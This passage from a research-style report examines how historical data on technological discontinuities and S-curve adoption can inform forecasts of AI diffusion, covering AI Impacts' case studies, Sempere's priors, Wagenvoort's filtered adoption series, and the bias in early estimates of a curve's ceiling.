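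*Historic trends in ship size* (AI Impacts, 2019) puts the *Great Eastern* 416 years ahead of the previous trend in tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity, and 407 years ahead in weight. Both figures assume exponential growth, which for warships had been roughly 0.4 percent a year. But warship growth kept speeding up, so a hyperbola fits it better than an exponential. A hyperbola reaches infinity on a definite date, in this case about 1869. On that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead, depending on the measure.

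The discontinuity could hardly have been larger on the hyperbola, because that curve reaches infinite ship size by 1869. The choice of curve also affects the warships. They have 17 discontinuities of over ten years on linear and exponential trends, equal to about a fifth of the total for the whole compilation, but none on the hyperbola. The hyperbola describes the past well, but using it to forecast the 1870s would have meant predicting infinitely large ships. That is a good reason to keep the exponential estimate, although its size then depends on a curve that did not fit the past data.

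Nuño Sempere's independent investigation of ships, in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, arrived at a much smaller figure than AI Impacts did. He measured length and found that no ship exceeded the *Great Eastern*'s 211 metres until 1899, which makes it 41 years ahead. He looked at how long other shipbuilders took to catch up, whereas AI Impacts looked at how long the old trend would have taken. The two results differ by a factor of ten because shipbuilding sped up after 1858.

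The ship was also a commercial failure. Its owners expected $700,000 from its American voyage and took in $120,000. Brunel had shown that such a ship was possible long before there was enough demand to fill one. AI Impacts did not record how widely people adopted the technologies in its compilation, so the compilation cannot show how often a jump came long before there was demand for it.

### Chess and image recognition

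Only two of the case studies concern AI, and neither contains a discontinuity of over ten years.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses the Swedish Chess Computer Association's yearly ratings of the best program from 1984 to 2018. The association plays programs against one another on standard hardware and rates them on the Elo scale, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. The paper treats progress as linear. The largest jump, in 2008, was four years' progress beyond the trend, and part of it came from faster computers that the association introduced at the same time as a strong new program.

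AlexNet is the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs label photographs. It persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* reports that every team mislabelled at least 25 percent of the images in 2010 and 2011, while AlexNet mislabelled 16.4 percent. The best error rate in 2010 was 28.2 percent, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*.

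If the best error in 2011 was exactly 25 percent, the past rate of improvement was 3.2 percentage points a year. AlexNet's gain of 8.6 points then equaled 2.7 years of progress at that rate but took one year, so the discontinuity was 1.7 years. For the discontinuity to reach ten years, the best error in 2011 would have to have been about 27.2 percent or higher, which implies a past rate of about one point a year or less.

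The compilation is weak evidence that AlexNet was an ordinary advance, because the past rate is based on a single yearly change, and one unusually good or bad year would alter the result. The chess record is much stronger, with 34 years of data, but it covers one narrow task. Grace says that two AI trends are not very many. Neither series covers language models, and the compilation has no later AI data.

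### From the totals to a base rate

AI Impacts calls the frequency of discontinuities in its sample a loose upper bound for similar trends. The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain discontinuities, so a random selection would probably contain fewer. This biases the sample towards dramatic cases, in addition to the survivorship bias that adoption records have. The upper bound is not strict because the researchers studied some trends over limited periods and may have missed discontinuities outside them.

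A forecaster could take several rates from the compilation, and they give very different answers for AI.

| Rate of robust discontinuities of over a century | Implied chance for one AI series over ten years |
|---|---|
| 32% of trends have at least one | Unknown, because the trends cover different lengths of time |
| 0.1% per trend per year | About 1% |
| 1.4% per new data point, with one new point a year | About 13% |
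| 1.4% per new data point, with one new point a month | About 82% |

The rate per data point is unsuitable for forecasting AI because it comes from datasets whose points are often years or decades apart, while AI developers may set new records every month. Recording AI progress more often raises the implied chance of a sudden jump from 13 to 82 percent, even though the progress itself is the same.

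The yearly rate is better, but it averages over very different periods. AI Impacts also gives a rate of about 0.02 percent across all years of all its metrics, and warns that this depends heavily on how many thousands of early years with poor data are included. Most of the discontinuities happened after 1800. Of the 14 robust ones that each represent more than a century of progress, seven fall between 1900 and 2020. If all 38 trends had covered those 120 years, the rate would be about 0.15 percent a year, and the true figure is somewhat higher because some trends end earlier. But only one of the seven, the superconductor, came after 1960.

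Measuring jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate may explain part of that decline. If a measure grows by 1 percent a year, a 10 percent rise counts as a discontinuity of about ten years, and a 2.7-fold rise counts as a century. At the 55 percent a year that Nordhaus found for computing after 1940, a ten-year discontinuity requires an 80-fold improvement in one step, and a century requires a factor of about 10¹⁹, so almost nothing could qualify. The low rate of century-long discontinuities is therefore nearly meaningless for fast-moving measures of AI, and a threefold improvement in a month could change the world without appearing in such a count. A forecaster should instead decide which multiple would matter and look for steps of that size.

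The rate of discontinuities also varies with the type of measure. AI Impacts sorted its metrics by how closely they match the purpose of the technology. "Features" are desirable qualities that are not the main purpose, such as the size of a ship. "Performance proxies" come close to the purpose, such as the amount of cotton one person can clean in a day. The 16 trends for features of products had 73 of the 88 discontinuities, an average of 4.6 each. The six performance proxies for products had two between them, neither of more than a century of progress. An AI benchmark that tests useful work resembles a performance proxy, while the number of parameters in a model is more like a feature. Six trends are too few to establish that performance proxies jump less often, but the difference makes sense, because a rich enthusiast can build an enormous ship more easily than a profitable one.

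AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* starts from the view that any particular discontinuity is quite unlikely. The group then reviewed arguments that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, is different from other technologies, and found them uncompelling, "but not decisively so". By 2020, Grace had concluded that large discontinuities were more common than she had thought, though still not that common.

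### Faster growth after a jump

Grace found a relatively sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of these a change coincided with a discontinuity. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the ceramic superconductor of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. The number of books produced in western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years after it, although the press caused no clear jump.

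Grace warns that she made this comparison quickly and that someone should check it. If it holds, an AI forecaster who sees a discontinuity should expect fast progress in the following years too. On average, robust discontinuities of over a century contributed 14 percent of the total progress in a trend, and 38 percent in trends that had at least one. Most progress therefore came from ordinary improvement, including improvement at the new, faster rate.

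### Objections to the method

Critics say that anyone can find one measure on which an invention was smooth and another on which it jumped. Nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph are examples. The telegraph was a huge advance for short messages, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have delivered anything longer than about 1,400 words sooner. Grace accepts that people can define any number of similar trends, so she prefers to count events and to give discontinuities as a share of the trends examined. Counting events prevents one pyramid from appearing as three cases, but it does not solve the problem of which measures to examine.

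Early records are sparse, and a missing entry can make gradual progress look like a discontinuity. In the available data, cotton gins of 1747 and 1788 each represent over a thousand years of progress, far more than the 10 to 25 years for Eli Whitney's famous gin of 1793. AI Impacts suspects that it lacks data on the machines in between. Figures for book production are fifty or a hundred years apart, so a figure a century ahead of the trend is unremarkable. AI Impacts labels such cases not robust. The 20 robust discontinuities are therefore much more reliable than the full 88, but deciding which ones are robust takes human judgment.

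Grace's judgement is hard for anyone else to reproduce. She writes that she would not be surprised if closer work changed one or two of the ten leading events, but would be surprised if the list gained or lost more than three. The shape of the trend is also a judgement. All ten trends that looked linear at some times and exponential at others had discontinuities, while the 20 with a consistent shape were about half as likely to have one. Some of the 88 may therefore reflect curves that fit badly. Land speed records have no discontinuity of over ten years if a researcher fits one straight line to them, but four if the researcher divides them into several lines.

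Sempere found the same problem in the time needed to travel around the world. He estimates that Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead of the trend if progress is measured in hours saved, and 27.5 years ahead if each halving of the time counts equally. For the first trip by aeroplane, in 1931, the two estimates are 11 and 40.5 years. He also warns that the *Great Eastern* is a poor guide to how often such jumps happen, because somebody had pointed it out to him for being surprising.

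### Sempere's list of 50 technologies

To reduce that bias, Sempere listed 50 technologies that he regarded as roughly randomly chosen. His *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports that between 4 and 12 of them, or 8 to 24 percent, had a big discontinuity. For technologies that have one at some point, he estimates the chance of it happening in a given year at about 1 percent. Multiplying the two percentages gives 0.08 to 0.24 percent a year for a technology about which nothing else is known, close to the 0.1 percent from AI Impacts.

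The agreement between the two lists is less impressive than it looks, because they count different things. Sempere judged technologies from their histories, without calculating years of progress. His data file (Sempere 2020, *Added techprior database*) has columns for whether a discontinuity is plausible, how large it was and whether it came at the beginning of the technology. For aviation, it lists a plausible discontinuity with the Wright brothers and gives its size as "big". AI Impacts found only one discontinuity of over ten years in aircraft speed records from 1903 to 1976, a British jet in 1956 that was 19 years ahead of the previous trend. Sempere's definition is more useful for asking whether AI will do something new in kind, while projecting a numerical series requires the one from AI Impacts.

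### Jumps in electronic components

A newer study, M'Hamdi and Jeong's *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026), uses product catalogues instead of hand-picked inventions. It combines 1.74 million records of electronic components from the distributors DigiKey and Mouser. A capability is one numerical property of one type of component, such as the clock speed of memory chips. For each year, the study takes the 99th percentile value among the products released. The frontier is the best of these values so far, and an "advance" is a rise in the frontier of more than about 26 percent from one usable year to the next.

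M'Hamdi and Jeong selected 29 capabilities by hand and found 63 episodes of advance, 49 of which (78 percent) lasted a single year. In 73 three-year windows that each begin with an advance, the first year supplied an average of 79 percent of the three-year gain. They conclude that progress comes in short bursts between periods of little change.

Their figures are weaker evidence for that than they seem. In their wider sample of 204 capabilities, an advance occurred in 270 of 2,449 yearly observations, or 11 percent. If advances at that rate were scattered at random, 89 percent of episodes would last one year, more than the 78 percent they found. The windows also begin with an advance by design, so the first year always contains a large gain and the other two may contain none. The results do show that advances of this size are rare, so a smooth forecast of such a series will be wrong in most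 individual years, even if it is right over a decade.

The study also defines jumps differently from the AI Impacts compilation, which measures them in years of progress at the previous rate. A rise of 26 percent equals ten years of progress for a component that had been improving by 2.3 percent a year, but only one year for a component that had been improving by 26 percent. Many of M'Hamdi and Jeong's advances would therefore not be discontinuities in AI Impacts' sense. Their measures, which track single properties of components, are also narrower than most in the earlier compilation. AI Impacts found no discontinuity of over ten years in telecommunications capacity between 1840 and 2015, a measure that combines many generations of equipment. Jumps in individual components can average out in a broader measure, which may be why Koh and Magee's functional measures looked so smooth.

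M'Hamdi and Jeong then tested whether the advances were predictable. One model used only the history of the frontier, such as recent gains and the time since the last advance. Another added 20 indicators of the products on sale and the competition between manufacturers. They trained both models on earlier years and scored them on each year from 2005 to 2023. The extra indicators made the forecasts worse in 15 of the 19 years. The larger model was also overconfident. When it gave an advance a 20 to 30 percent chance, one followed only 10.7 percent of the time.

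They also looked for a regular rhythm in the gaps between advances, but no pattern remained reliable once they allowed for slow changes in the rate of progress and for the number of tests they had run. Grace's missile example suggests that some jumps are predictable when a physical threshold is known in advance, but catalogue data contain no such thresholds. In a composite forecast of AI, it is therefore easier to justify adding a chance of a jump in any year than choosing the year it will happen.

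## How many adoption curves survive a check for quality and completeness?

Comin and Hobijn left users of CHAT to decide which series suit their purpose, and a forecaster who pools several datasets must make that decision for hundreds of series. In the fourth chapter of his Oxford thesis, Benjamin Wagenvoort pooled 1,362 series on 339 distinct technologies and kept 120, each for a different technology. The August 2026 version of the chapter, a working paper by Wagenvoort and colleagues, also uses 120 series.

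The pool combines CHAT and HATCH with data from the World Bank, the International Energy Agency, Our World in Data, the historians of technology Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, and RethinkX, a think tank that forecasts technological disruption. Wagenvoort wanted mature technologies so he could test his forecasts by hindcasting, as Nagy and colleagues had done for costs.

| Step | Series removed | Series left | Technologies left | Observations left |
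|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | – | 1,362 | 339 | 56,014 |
| Cut off periods of decline | 0 | 1,362 | 339 | 49,605 |
| Fewer than ten observations | 404 | 958 | 290 | 45,665 |
| Not past 80 percent of the estimated ceiling | 290 | 668 | 216 | 31,998 |
| Fewer than five observations below 35 percent of the ceiling | 211 | 457 | 155 | 26,125 |
| Duplicates of one technology | 302 | 155 | 155 | 7,398 |
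| Implausible ceiling or poor data | 34 | 121 | 121 | 6,084 |
| Outlying observations | 0 | 121 | 121 | 6,032 |
| Near-identical series | 1 | 120 | 120 | 5,991 |

A series with several faults counts only under the first check it fails, so the number removed at each step depends on the order of the checks. The number of series removed is also a poor measure of how many technologies were lost. Removing duplicates eliminated 302 series but no technologies, whereas the saturation check removed 74 technologies, more than any other step.

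### Which filters suit a young technology?

The ten-observation minimum exists because a curve fitted to fewer points is unstable. Wagenvoort reports similar results with a minimum of eight or twelve. A forecaster who matches weighted donors to a target doesn't need to fit a curve to each donor, so a shorter record can be usable if the forecast is also short. Like the ten-year rule for cost records, the minimum excludes short-lived products. It can't sensibly apply to the target, because a yearly record of chatbot use that starts in late 2022 has at most five observations by 2026.

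The saturation filter drops a series unless it has passed 80 percent of its estimated ceiling. Testing whether technologies level off in the same way requires records in which they did level off. *Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science* (2017), a study of policies for private road transport, adds that, mathematically, determining how fast one technology is replacing another requires data that extend beyond the midpoint of the curve. Such data exist only for technologies that already have more than half of the market.

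A forecaster of a young technology should not limit the pool to completed adoption curves. A comparison technology's record has to run past the young technology's present stage by the length of the forecast, but it doesn't have to reach a ceiling. If 20 percent of a population uses AI and the forecast covers ten years, a technology that grew from 20 percent in 2005 to 60 percent in 2015 has enough data, even if it is still growing today. Dropping such technologies makes the pool older and less like AI. Estimating a ceiling still requires completed curves, so it makes sense to use the wider pool for the next several years and the narrower one for the long run.

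Including unsaturated series can also change the conclusions. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, covers 31 technologies in 139 countries, among them recent digital and renewable ones. It finds that the gap in intensity of use between rich and developing economies widened for older technologies but has begun to close for those introduced after 2000. A pool limited to saturated series would contain few of these newer technologies.

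The saturation filter lets some unfinished curves through because standard fits tend to place their ceilings too low. Lithium-ion batteries, satellite launches and high-speed rail all passed the 80 percent test, but Wagenvoort removed them by eye because their curves showed no sign of bending towards a ceiling.

The requirement for early observations is worth keeping, and a forecaster of AI should make it stricter. Five observations below 35 percent of the ceiling are enough to study the shape of a whole curve, but they may all lie between 20 and 35 percent. In Wagenvoort's forecasting test, only 68 of the 120 technologies had five observations by the time they reached 5 percent of their ceiling. A forecaster who thinks AI is at that stage has 68 possible analogues, and most of them have only a few early observations to match.

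Wagenvoort scored each series to choose among duplicates. A series gained points for covering the whole world, having many observations, having at least five of them below 5 percent of the ceiling, and having no gap longer than a year. It lost points for gaps of five years or more. Without this step, mobile phones would have counted once for every country with phone statistics. The preference for global series is wrong for a forecast of AI in one country, though, because national curves usually rise faster than world totals.

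He removed 34 series for an implausible ceiling or poor data. One of them, British GDP, is not a technology. Seven had an estimated ceiling that moved by more than half when he left out the last fifth of the data. Seven failed another test because they were growing nearly as fast at the end as in the middle. The counts of cheques and long-stay hospital beds jumped suddenly, while iron ore, cobalt and nickel fluctuated throughout. Nine series, including hernia operations and coronary bypasses, passed every numerical test, but he judged them too short to tell a ceiling from noise. He also took out solar and battery technologies, partly to keep them separate from his later forecasts of solar and wind power.

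A forecaster should drop records with errors but keep erratic ones whose fluctuations really happened. The S-curve model assumes smooth growth, so removing erratic series makes the remaining technologies look more predictable than technologies in general. The batteries and other growing technologies should also go back into the pool.

Wagenvoort checked how much these judgements matter by restoring the 34 series and the near-identical one. One of them, annual space launches, left nothing to forecast, so the check used 154 technologies. The accuracy of his preferred model hardly changed. This is good evidence that the removals by eye did little harm, but the check did not include the 905 series removed by the tests of length and completeness. He also got similar results with saturation thresholds of 70 and 90 percent, but even 70 percent requires a curve well past its midpoint.

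### The 120 technologies

| Sector | Series | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 30 | Cement, electric steel |
| Transport | 19 | Railways, diesel locomotives |
| Agriculture | 19 | Tractors, fertiliser |
| Health | 17 | Vaccines, organ transplants |
| Energy | 15 | Coal, gas, nuclear power |
| Information and communication | 10 | Radio, television, internet |
| Household technologies | 4 | Dishwashers, flush toilets |
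| Financial services | 2 | Cash machines, shops that accept cards |
| Education | 2 | Primary and secondary school enrolment |
| Military | 1 | Nuclear weapons |
| Other services | 1 | Monasteries |

Industry, transport, agriculture and health supply 85 of the 120 series. Information and communication, the sector an AI forecaster would probably want most, supplies 10. The original pool had far more series from this sector, but many recorded the same product in different countries, and many of the remaining technologies had not levelled off. If all 120 series had equal weight in a composite, other sectors would make up more than nine tenths of it.

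Wagenvoort deliberately kept borderline cases. The monastery series covers Europe from 1113 to 1165, and he counts it as a form of organisational technology. The list also includes South Korea's gold reserves, pineapple production and cigarettes smoked per person in the United States. The gold series has the worst fit, with the S-curve accounting for less than half of its variation. Another series tracks the speed of marine engines in revolutions per minute, which measures performance rather than how many ships used the engines. Wagenvoort says his results are not sensitive to the borderline cases, but a single odd series can receive a large weight by chance in a weighted composite.

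The 120 curves also represent fewer than 120 independent histories. Three are for hybrid corn, counted in different ways, and three are for ammonia production. There are six vaccines and five kinds of transplant. Shipping appears as sailing ships, steamships, motor ships and total tonnage. The final check flagged pairs whose deviations from their fitted curves had a correlation above 0.95, and only one pair did, the polio and diphtheria–tetanus–pertussis vaccines in India. But two series can share most of their causes and still fall well below that threshold.

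Nearly a third of the records are American, and many others are world totals. Some have very few observations. The one for flush toilets in the United States has 12 for the 130 years from 1860 to 1989, so it can't be matched to a year-by-year record of AI.

### Missing values, yearly flows and manual corrections

CHAT and HATCH have only national figures for some technologies. For these, Wagenvoort added the national figures to approximate a world total and treated missing values as zero. He acknowledges that this may understate early adoption, when few countries published statistics. It can also make growth look too fast. Suppose country A has 10, 20 and 40 machines in three successive years, and country B has 5, 10 and 20 but publishes only the third figure. The true total doubles each year, from 15 to 30 to 60. The calculated total goes from 10 to 20 to 60, so it triples in the third year.

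The opposite happens when a country stops publishing data. The total drops although nobody has given up the technology, and a program that looks for the start of a decline may cut the series there. A forecaster could avoid both errors by adding up only the countries with complete records, but the total would then cover less of the world.

For the Hib and rubella vaccines, the source gave the percentage of people vaccinated, which cannot be added across countries, so Wagenvoort took a simple average. Both series are labelled "World", but each is the average of two countries.

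Some sources report how many units people bought or made each year, but the S-curve should describe how many are in use. Wagenvoort estimated stocks by adding up these yearly figures from the first year on record, as if there had been no units before then. If 100 machines were already in use and buyers add 10 a year, the true stock grows 9 percent between the first and second years, from 110 to 120, while the calculated stock doubles from 10 to 20. A running total also ignores machines that people scrap, so it can never fall. He says few of the final series are running totals, but the list includes the production of milk, beer, cement and salt, so users should check the data files to see which ones are.

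Many corrections depended on his judgement. A program searched each series for the year in which growth gave way to decline, so that he could cut off everything after it. He inspected the 306 series where the program found such a year and changed the result in 85. In 80 of these he put observations back, because ordinary fluctuations near the ceiling had looked like a decline. For British steamships, for example, the program placed the start of the decline in 1910, and he moved it to 1930. Cutting off the declines removed about 11 percent of all observations, which a forecaster should restore.

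Wagenvoort also deleted outliers. He was clearly right to remove a value for British shipping in 1910, which was probably a typing error. But he also removed accurate figures for American bauxite production from 1942 to 1944, when the war raised demand for aluminium, and for South Korean gold reserves in the years before the financial crisis of 1997. He removed them because the events behind them had nothing to do with diffusion, which is reasonable in a study of the shape of diffusion. A forecaster should keep them, because shocks could also affect the adoption of AI.

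### Survivorship bias

Wagenvoort concedes that his sources concentrate on successful technologies. His filters narrow the sample further, to well-behaved technologies that nearly completed their curves, and he says his model assumes S-curve growth. He found that forecasts made at 5 percent of the ceiling are typically right to within a factor of two. This result therefore applies to technologies that went on to complete an S-curve, and nobody knows at 5 percent whether a technology will do so. Forecasts were also more accurate for technologies that fitted the curve better, which suggests that a sample with more poorly fitting technologies would have larger errors. On the other hand, he expects cleaner data to reduce the errors, because some of them come from faulty measurement.

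At least 27 of the 120 series come through RethinkX, which describes its data as covering hundreds of examples of technology-driven disruption. A collection chosen this way probably includes few technologies that people expected to be disruptive but that failed.

Failures are hard to find elsewhere too. Statistical offices usually start counting a product once many people own it, and manufacturers have little reason to publish sales of something they are about to withdraw. A failed design may also be hidden inside a broader category, such as cars or engines. The few figures that exist often cover too few years to pass a length test.

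The filters also bias estimates of speed. On a logistic curve, growing from 1 to 80 percent of the ceiling takes about 6/k years, where k is the growth constant. If the data end in 2020, a technology that reached 1 percent in 1900 passes the saturation filter with any k above 0.05, so it can take up to 88 years to go from 10 to 90 percent. One that reached 1 percent in 1990 needs a k above 0.20, so it can take at most 22 years. Adoption would therefore appear to speed up in the pool even if new technologies spread no faster than old ones. Wagenvoort finds that growth rates rise roughly exponentially with the year in which a record starts, but he warns that slow new technologies may be missing. They are probably also missing from the HATCH results of Greene and colleagues.

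The effect on the ceiling can be just as large. Suppose 100 technologies each reach 5 percent of households, and then 60 go on to 90 percent while 40 stall at 10 percent. Their average final level is 58 percent. If compilers recorded 55 of the successes and only 5 of the stalled technologies, the average in the dataset would be 83 percent. Neither average is a good forecast for a single technology, which will end near 10 or near 90, but the dataset makes the low outcome look rare. Tankwa warns that careless use of S-curves can make contested processes seem inevitable, and a pool of completed curves encourages that mistake.

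Some stalled technologies pass the saturation filter, because Wagenvoort compares each technology with a ceiling estimated from its own record. In the 1970s some forecasters expected nuclear power to become a dominant source of energy, but its share of the world's useful energy levelled off at about 4.5 percent in the 1990s. It still passes the filter. When Wagenvoort drew all 120 curves on a common scale, each one ended at its own ceiling, so nuclear power looks as complete as the telephone. A forecaster who uses the scaled curve can see the shape of nuclear power's growth, but not that it stopped far below expectations.

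He also tested his forecasting method on nuclear power. Using data up to 1974, before the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, his median forecast for 2024 was about 11,000 terawatt-hours. The actual figure was about 2,500, near the low end of the forecast's 95 percent range but within it. With data up to 1984, when growth had already slowed, the forecast matched the later trend reasonably well. An early forecast that doesn't allow for stalling can be wrong by a factor of four, even for a technology that passed every filter.

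How much survivorship bias matters for AI depends on how widely AI is already used. Products that failed before one percent of people had tried them are irrelevant to a forecast for a technology that a fifth of people already use. The relevant failures are those that stalled after reaching a similar level, and there are presumably fewer of them. But this reasoning applies better to AI as a whole than to a particular use, such as AI agents in small firms, which may still be at the stage where many products fail.

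Wagenvoort writes that data on failed technologies that levelled off at low adoption would be among the most useful additions to his work. Partial substitutes include the technologies that Farmer and Lafond excluded, the CHAT series that shrank without a successor, and AI Impacts' list of plateaus. None of these is a list of products that failed to find users, so they can show that stalling happens but not how often.

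People compiling data on AI can still record failures as they occur. Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking is planning a public data resource on technological change, hosted by Our World in Data, that will cover how quickly AI tools spread. If it follows a fixed list of tools from their release, including those that lose their users, forecasters will later be able to calculate a failure rate, which they cannot do from the historical datasets.

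## Can measurements of different technologies be put in common units?

The 120 series that passed Wagenvoort's filters include kilometres of railway, tonnes of cement, numbers of heart transplants and percentages of vaccinated children. These figures cannot be meaningfully averaged without first converting them to a common unit. There is no physical conversion between railways and vaccines, but there is one between energy sources. Wagenvoort uses figures for useful energy, calculated by multiplying the primary energy from each source by an efficiency factor, so that coal, gas and nuclear power can be compared in terawatt-hours.

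Measurements of most technologies can be put in common units by dividing out whatever differs between them. Researchers do this in several ways, each of which discards a different part of the data. A forecaster has to check that the forecast does not depend on the discarded part.

### Use compared with the average country

Comin and Hobijn propose a conversion for intensive measures in CHAT. They divide use by population, take the logarithm, and then remove the average across countries for the same technology in the same year:

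z = ln(u) − average of ln(u) across countries

Here u is use per person. The unit drops out because counting telephones in thousands lowers every country's logarithm by the same amount, including the average. A z of 0.69 means that a country uses twice as much as the average, whether the technology is the tractor or the telephone. (The average here is a geometric mean, because it comes from logarithms.)

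The conversion assumes that a doubling matters equally for every technology and that the average always covers the same countries. The second assumption often fails in historical data. Suppose two countries have 80 and 20 telephones per 100 people. Their geometric mean is 40, so the first country has twice the average. If a third country with one telephone per 100 people starts publishing statistics, the mean falls to 11.7 and the first country rises to 6.8 times the average, although it still has 80 telephones per 100 people.

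This conversion removes too much information for forecasting how fast AI will spread. If every country doubled its use of AI next year, no country's z would change, because subtracting the average removes the technology's overall growth. Only each country's position relative to the others remains, which is useful for asking whether countries that were ahead with computers and the internet will also be ahead with AI.

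### Years behind a leading country

Comin and Hobijn also describe a conversion into time:

lag = t − s

A country's lag is the number of years since the United States last had the same level of use per person. If a country had 30 telephones per 100 people in 1975, and the United States last had 30 in 1950, the lag is 25 years. The lag is in years for every technology. It also stays the same if the forecaster replaces the number of telephones with its square or its logarithm, because the lag depends only on when the two levels were equal.

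The method assumes that other countries pass through the same levels as the leader and that the leader's use keeps rising. If the leader's use falls, the method can understate the lag, because it counts from the last year the leader was at a given level. Suppose American use of some machine rose through 30 per 100 people in 1920, peaked, and fell back through 30 in 1960. For a country that reaches 30 in 1970 on the way up, the method would give a lag of 10 years, although the country is 50 years behind.

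Lags are useful for forecasting when AI use in one country will reach the current level in another. They are less useful for the leading country, because no other country is ahead of it. The cut-off that limits Comin and Mestieri's adoption lags for recent technologies also applies to AI, so in 2026 no measured lag in chatbot use can exceed four years.

### Share of the saturation level

Dividing a series by its ceiling gives a number between 0 and 1:

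share of saturation = y / L

Dividing each technology's measurements by their eventual maximum removes both the unit and the size of the market, so cement and telephones fit on one chart. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the same relationship for the Bass model, a 1969 formula that marketing researchers use for new products. The number of adopters at time t is m × F(t), where m is the number who will ever adopt and F(t) is the fraction of them who have adopted by time t. Comparing products by F therefore requires knowing m.

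Converting a measurement to a share of its ceiling assumes that the ceiling exists, stays fixed and is known. For a young technology, the choice of ceiling can determine the forecast. Suppose that 20 percent of adults use an AI product and that use is currently growing 30 percent a year. If the ceiling is 40 percent of adults, the product is at its midpoint, and on a logistic curve it reaches nine tenths of the ceiling in 3.7 years. If the ceiling is 90 percent of adults, the product is at only 22 percent of its ceiling and takes nearly nine years to reach nine tenths of it. The forecaster would match the product to the middle of older technologies' curves under the lower ceiling, and to a much earlier stage under the higher one.

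### Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

On a logistic curve, the growth in each moment is

growth = k × y × (1 − y/L)

The ceiling, L, appears only in the bracket, which equals 0.95 when a technology has reached 5 percent of its ceiling, so at that point the ceiling has slowed growth by only a twentieth. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that early data contain plenty of information about k but very little about L or the midpoint. Three exact observations would be enough to calculate all three constants, but only if the curve is logistic.

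If adoption doesn't follow a logistic curve, even perfect early data may not reveal its ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues construct a family of S-curves that grow exponentially until they reach half of their ceiling and only then slow down. Two such curves with ceilings of 40 and 90 percent of adults can be identical until both reach 20 percent. Something similar could happen with a real technology if enthusiasts adopt it first and behave differently from everyone else, because data on the enthusiasts wouldn't show how the rest will behave. Fitting a logistic curve to such data produces an estimate of the ceiling, but the estimate's precision comes from the choice of formula.

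Epidemic forecasts can have large errors. A peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 predicted that worldwide COVID-19 infections would peak that October and total 14.12 million. According to Sandberg and colleagues, the true number was at least ten times as high by September 2021. Some of the error came from new waves of infection, which a single S-curve cannot represent. AI could have the same problem if each generation of systems attracts new kinds of user. Sandberg and colleagues also find that when such forecasts fail, the fitted curve typically puts the turning point close to the present.

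Baek, Farias and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model*, prove a minimum waiting time for the Bass model, which separates people who adopt independently from people who imitate earlier adopters. Let M be the eventual number of adopters and n the number observed so far. For any unbiased estimate of M, the squared error, as a fraction of M squared, is at least of the order of

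M² / n³

With a million eventual adopters, 1,000 observations give a value of 1,000, which makes the estimate worthless. With 10,000 observations the value falls to 1, and with 100,000 it is 0.001. Useful estimates therefore need more than about M^(2/3) adopters, where M is the eventual total, or one percent of the total in this example. When imitation drives adoption, reaching this number takes two thirds of the time until yearly new adopters peak. It takes less time if many people adopt independently.

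This is a best case, because Baek and colleagues assume that the Bass model is correct, that the analyst knows the rates of imitation and independent adoption, and that the data record the moment of every adoption. Yearly survey figures for AI are far less detailed. The proof also applies only to estimates based solely on the technology's own record. Baek and colleagues point out that outside information about the size of the population can overcome the limit, which is a good argument for taking the ceiling from donors.

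### The downward bias and its correction

In the third chapter of his thesis, Wagenvoort found that standard fits place the ceiling too low. He simulated 10,000 records from a logistic curve with k = 0.3 and modest noise, then estimated the ceiling from 50 yearly observations ending at different points on the curve. When the last observation was at 5 percent of the true ceiling, the median estimate was 40 percent of that ceiling, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 20 and 55 percent. The midpoint was then ten years away, but the median estimate put it seven years away. The bias in the ceiling estimate lasted until 30 to 40 percent of the curve was visible.

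That estimation method suited the noise in the simulated data. Wagenvoort also tried ordinary curve fitting, which minimises errors in the original units and did not suit the noise. The median estimate improved to 0.7 times the true ceiling, but the middle half of the estimates now ranged from 0.2 to 20 times the true ceiling. A forecaster who fits a curve to early data with standard software could easily get either kind of error.

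The size of the bias depends on the set-up. The bias ended at about 25 percent of the curve when the simulated record grew from a fixed starting date, and at about 20 percent with the Gompertz curve, an S-curve whose growth rate falls from the start. In every version, the ceilings estimated from early data were too low.

Because the error is predictable, Wagenvoort can estimate its size and correct for it:

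1. Fit a logistic curve to the real record, which gives a first estimate of the ceiling, the midpoint, k and the amount of noise.
2. Simulate many records with the same k and noise but a known ceiling, cut them off at different stages, and fit a curve to each. For every stage, calculate the average ratio of the estimated ceiling to the known one.
3. Find the simulated stage that resembles the real record, by comparing how far the last observation lies from the estimated midpoint.
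4. Divide the first estimate of the ceiling by the average ratio for that stage, then estimate k and the midpoint again with the corrected ceiling.

If the first estimate is 4,000 and the average ratio at that stage is 0.4, the corrected ceiling is 10,000. The method works because the estimates of k and the noise are roughly right even early on. In the simulations, it brought the median estimate at 5 percent close to the true ceiling, and the middle half of the estimates fell between 0.6 and 1.25 times the true ceiling.

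The correction depends on conditions that early AI data are unlikely to meet. The analyst must know the form of the noise, and its size must be proportional in a particular way, so that the bias depends on the stage of the curve and not on the absolute numbers. Results got worse when Wagenvoort doubled the noise in his simulations from 0.1 to 0.2. His own data on solar panels and electric cars had noise of roughly 0.4 to 0.5, and the electric car series had only 15 observations, which is still more than a yearly record of chatbot use has. He therefore presents the corrected forecasts, including one that electric cars will make up about 70 percent of new car sales by 2030, as illustrations of the method.

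### Do shares and levels behave alike?

Some series are already shares of a population or market, such as the percentage of households with a dishwasher. Others are levels, such as the number of tractors. If the two kinds grew differently, pooling them would be a mistake. Wagenvoort compared his 42 share series with his 78 level series, using several statistical tests for each property.

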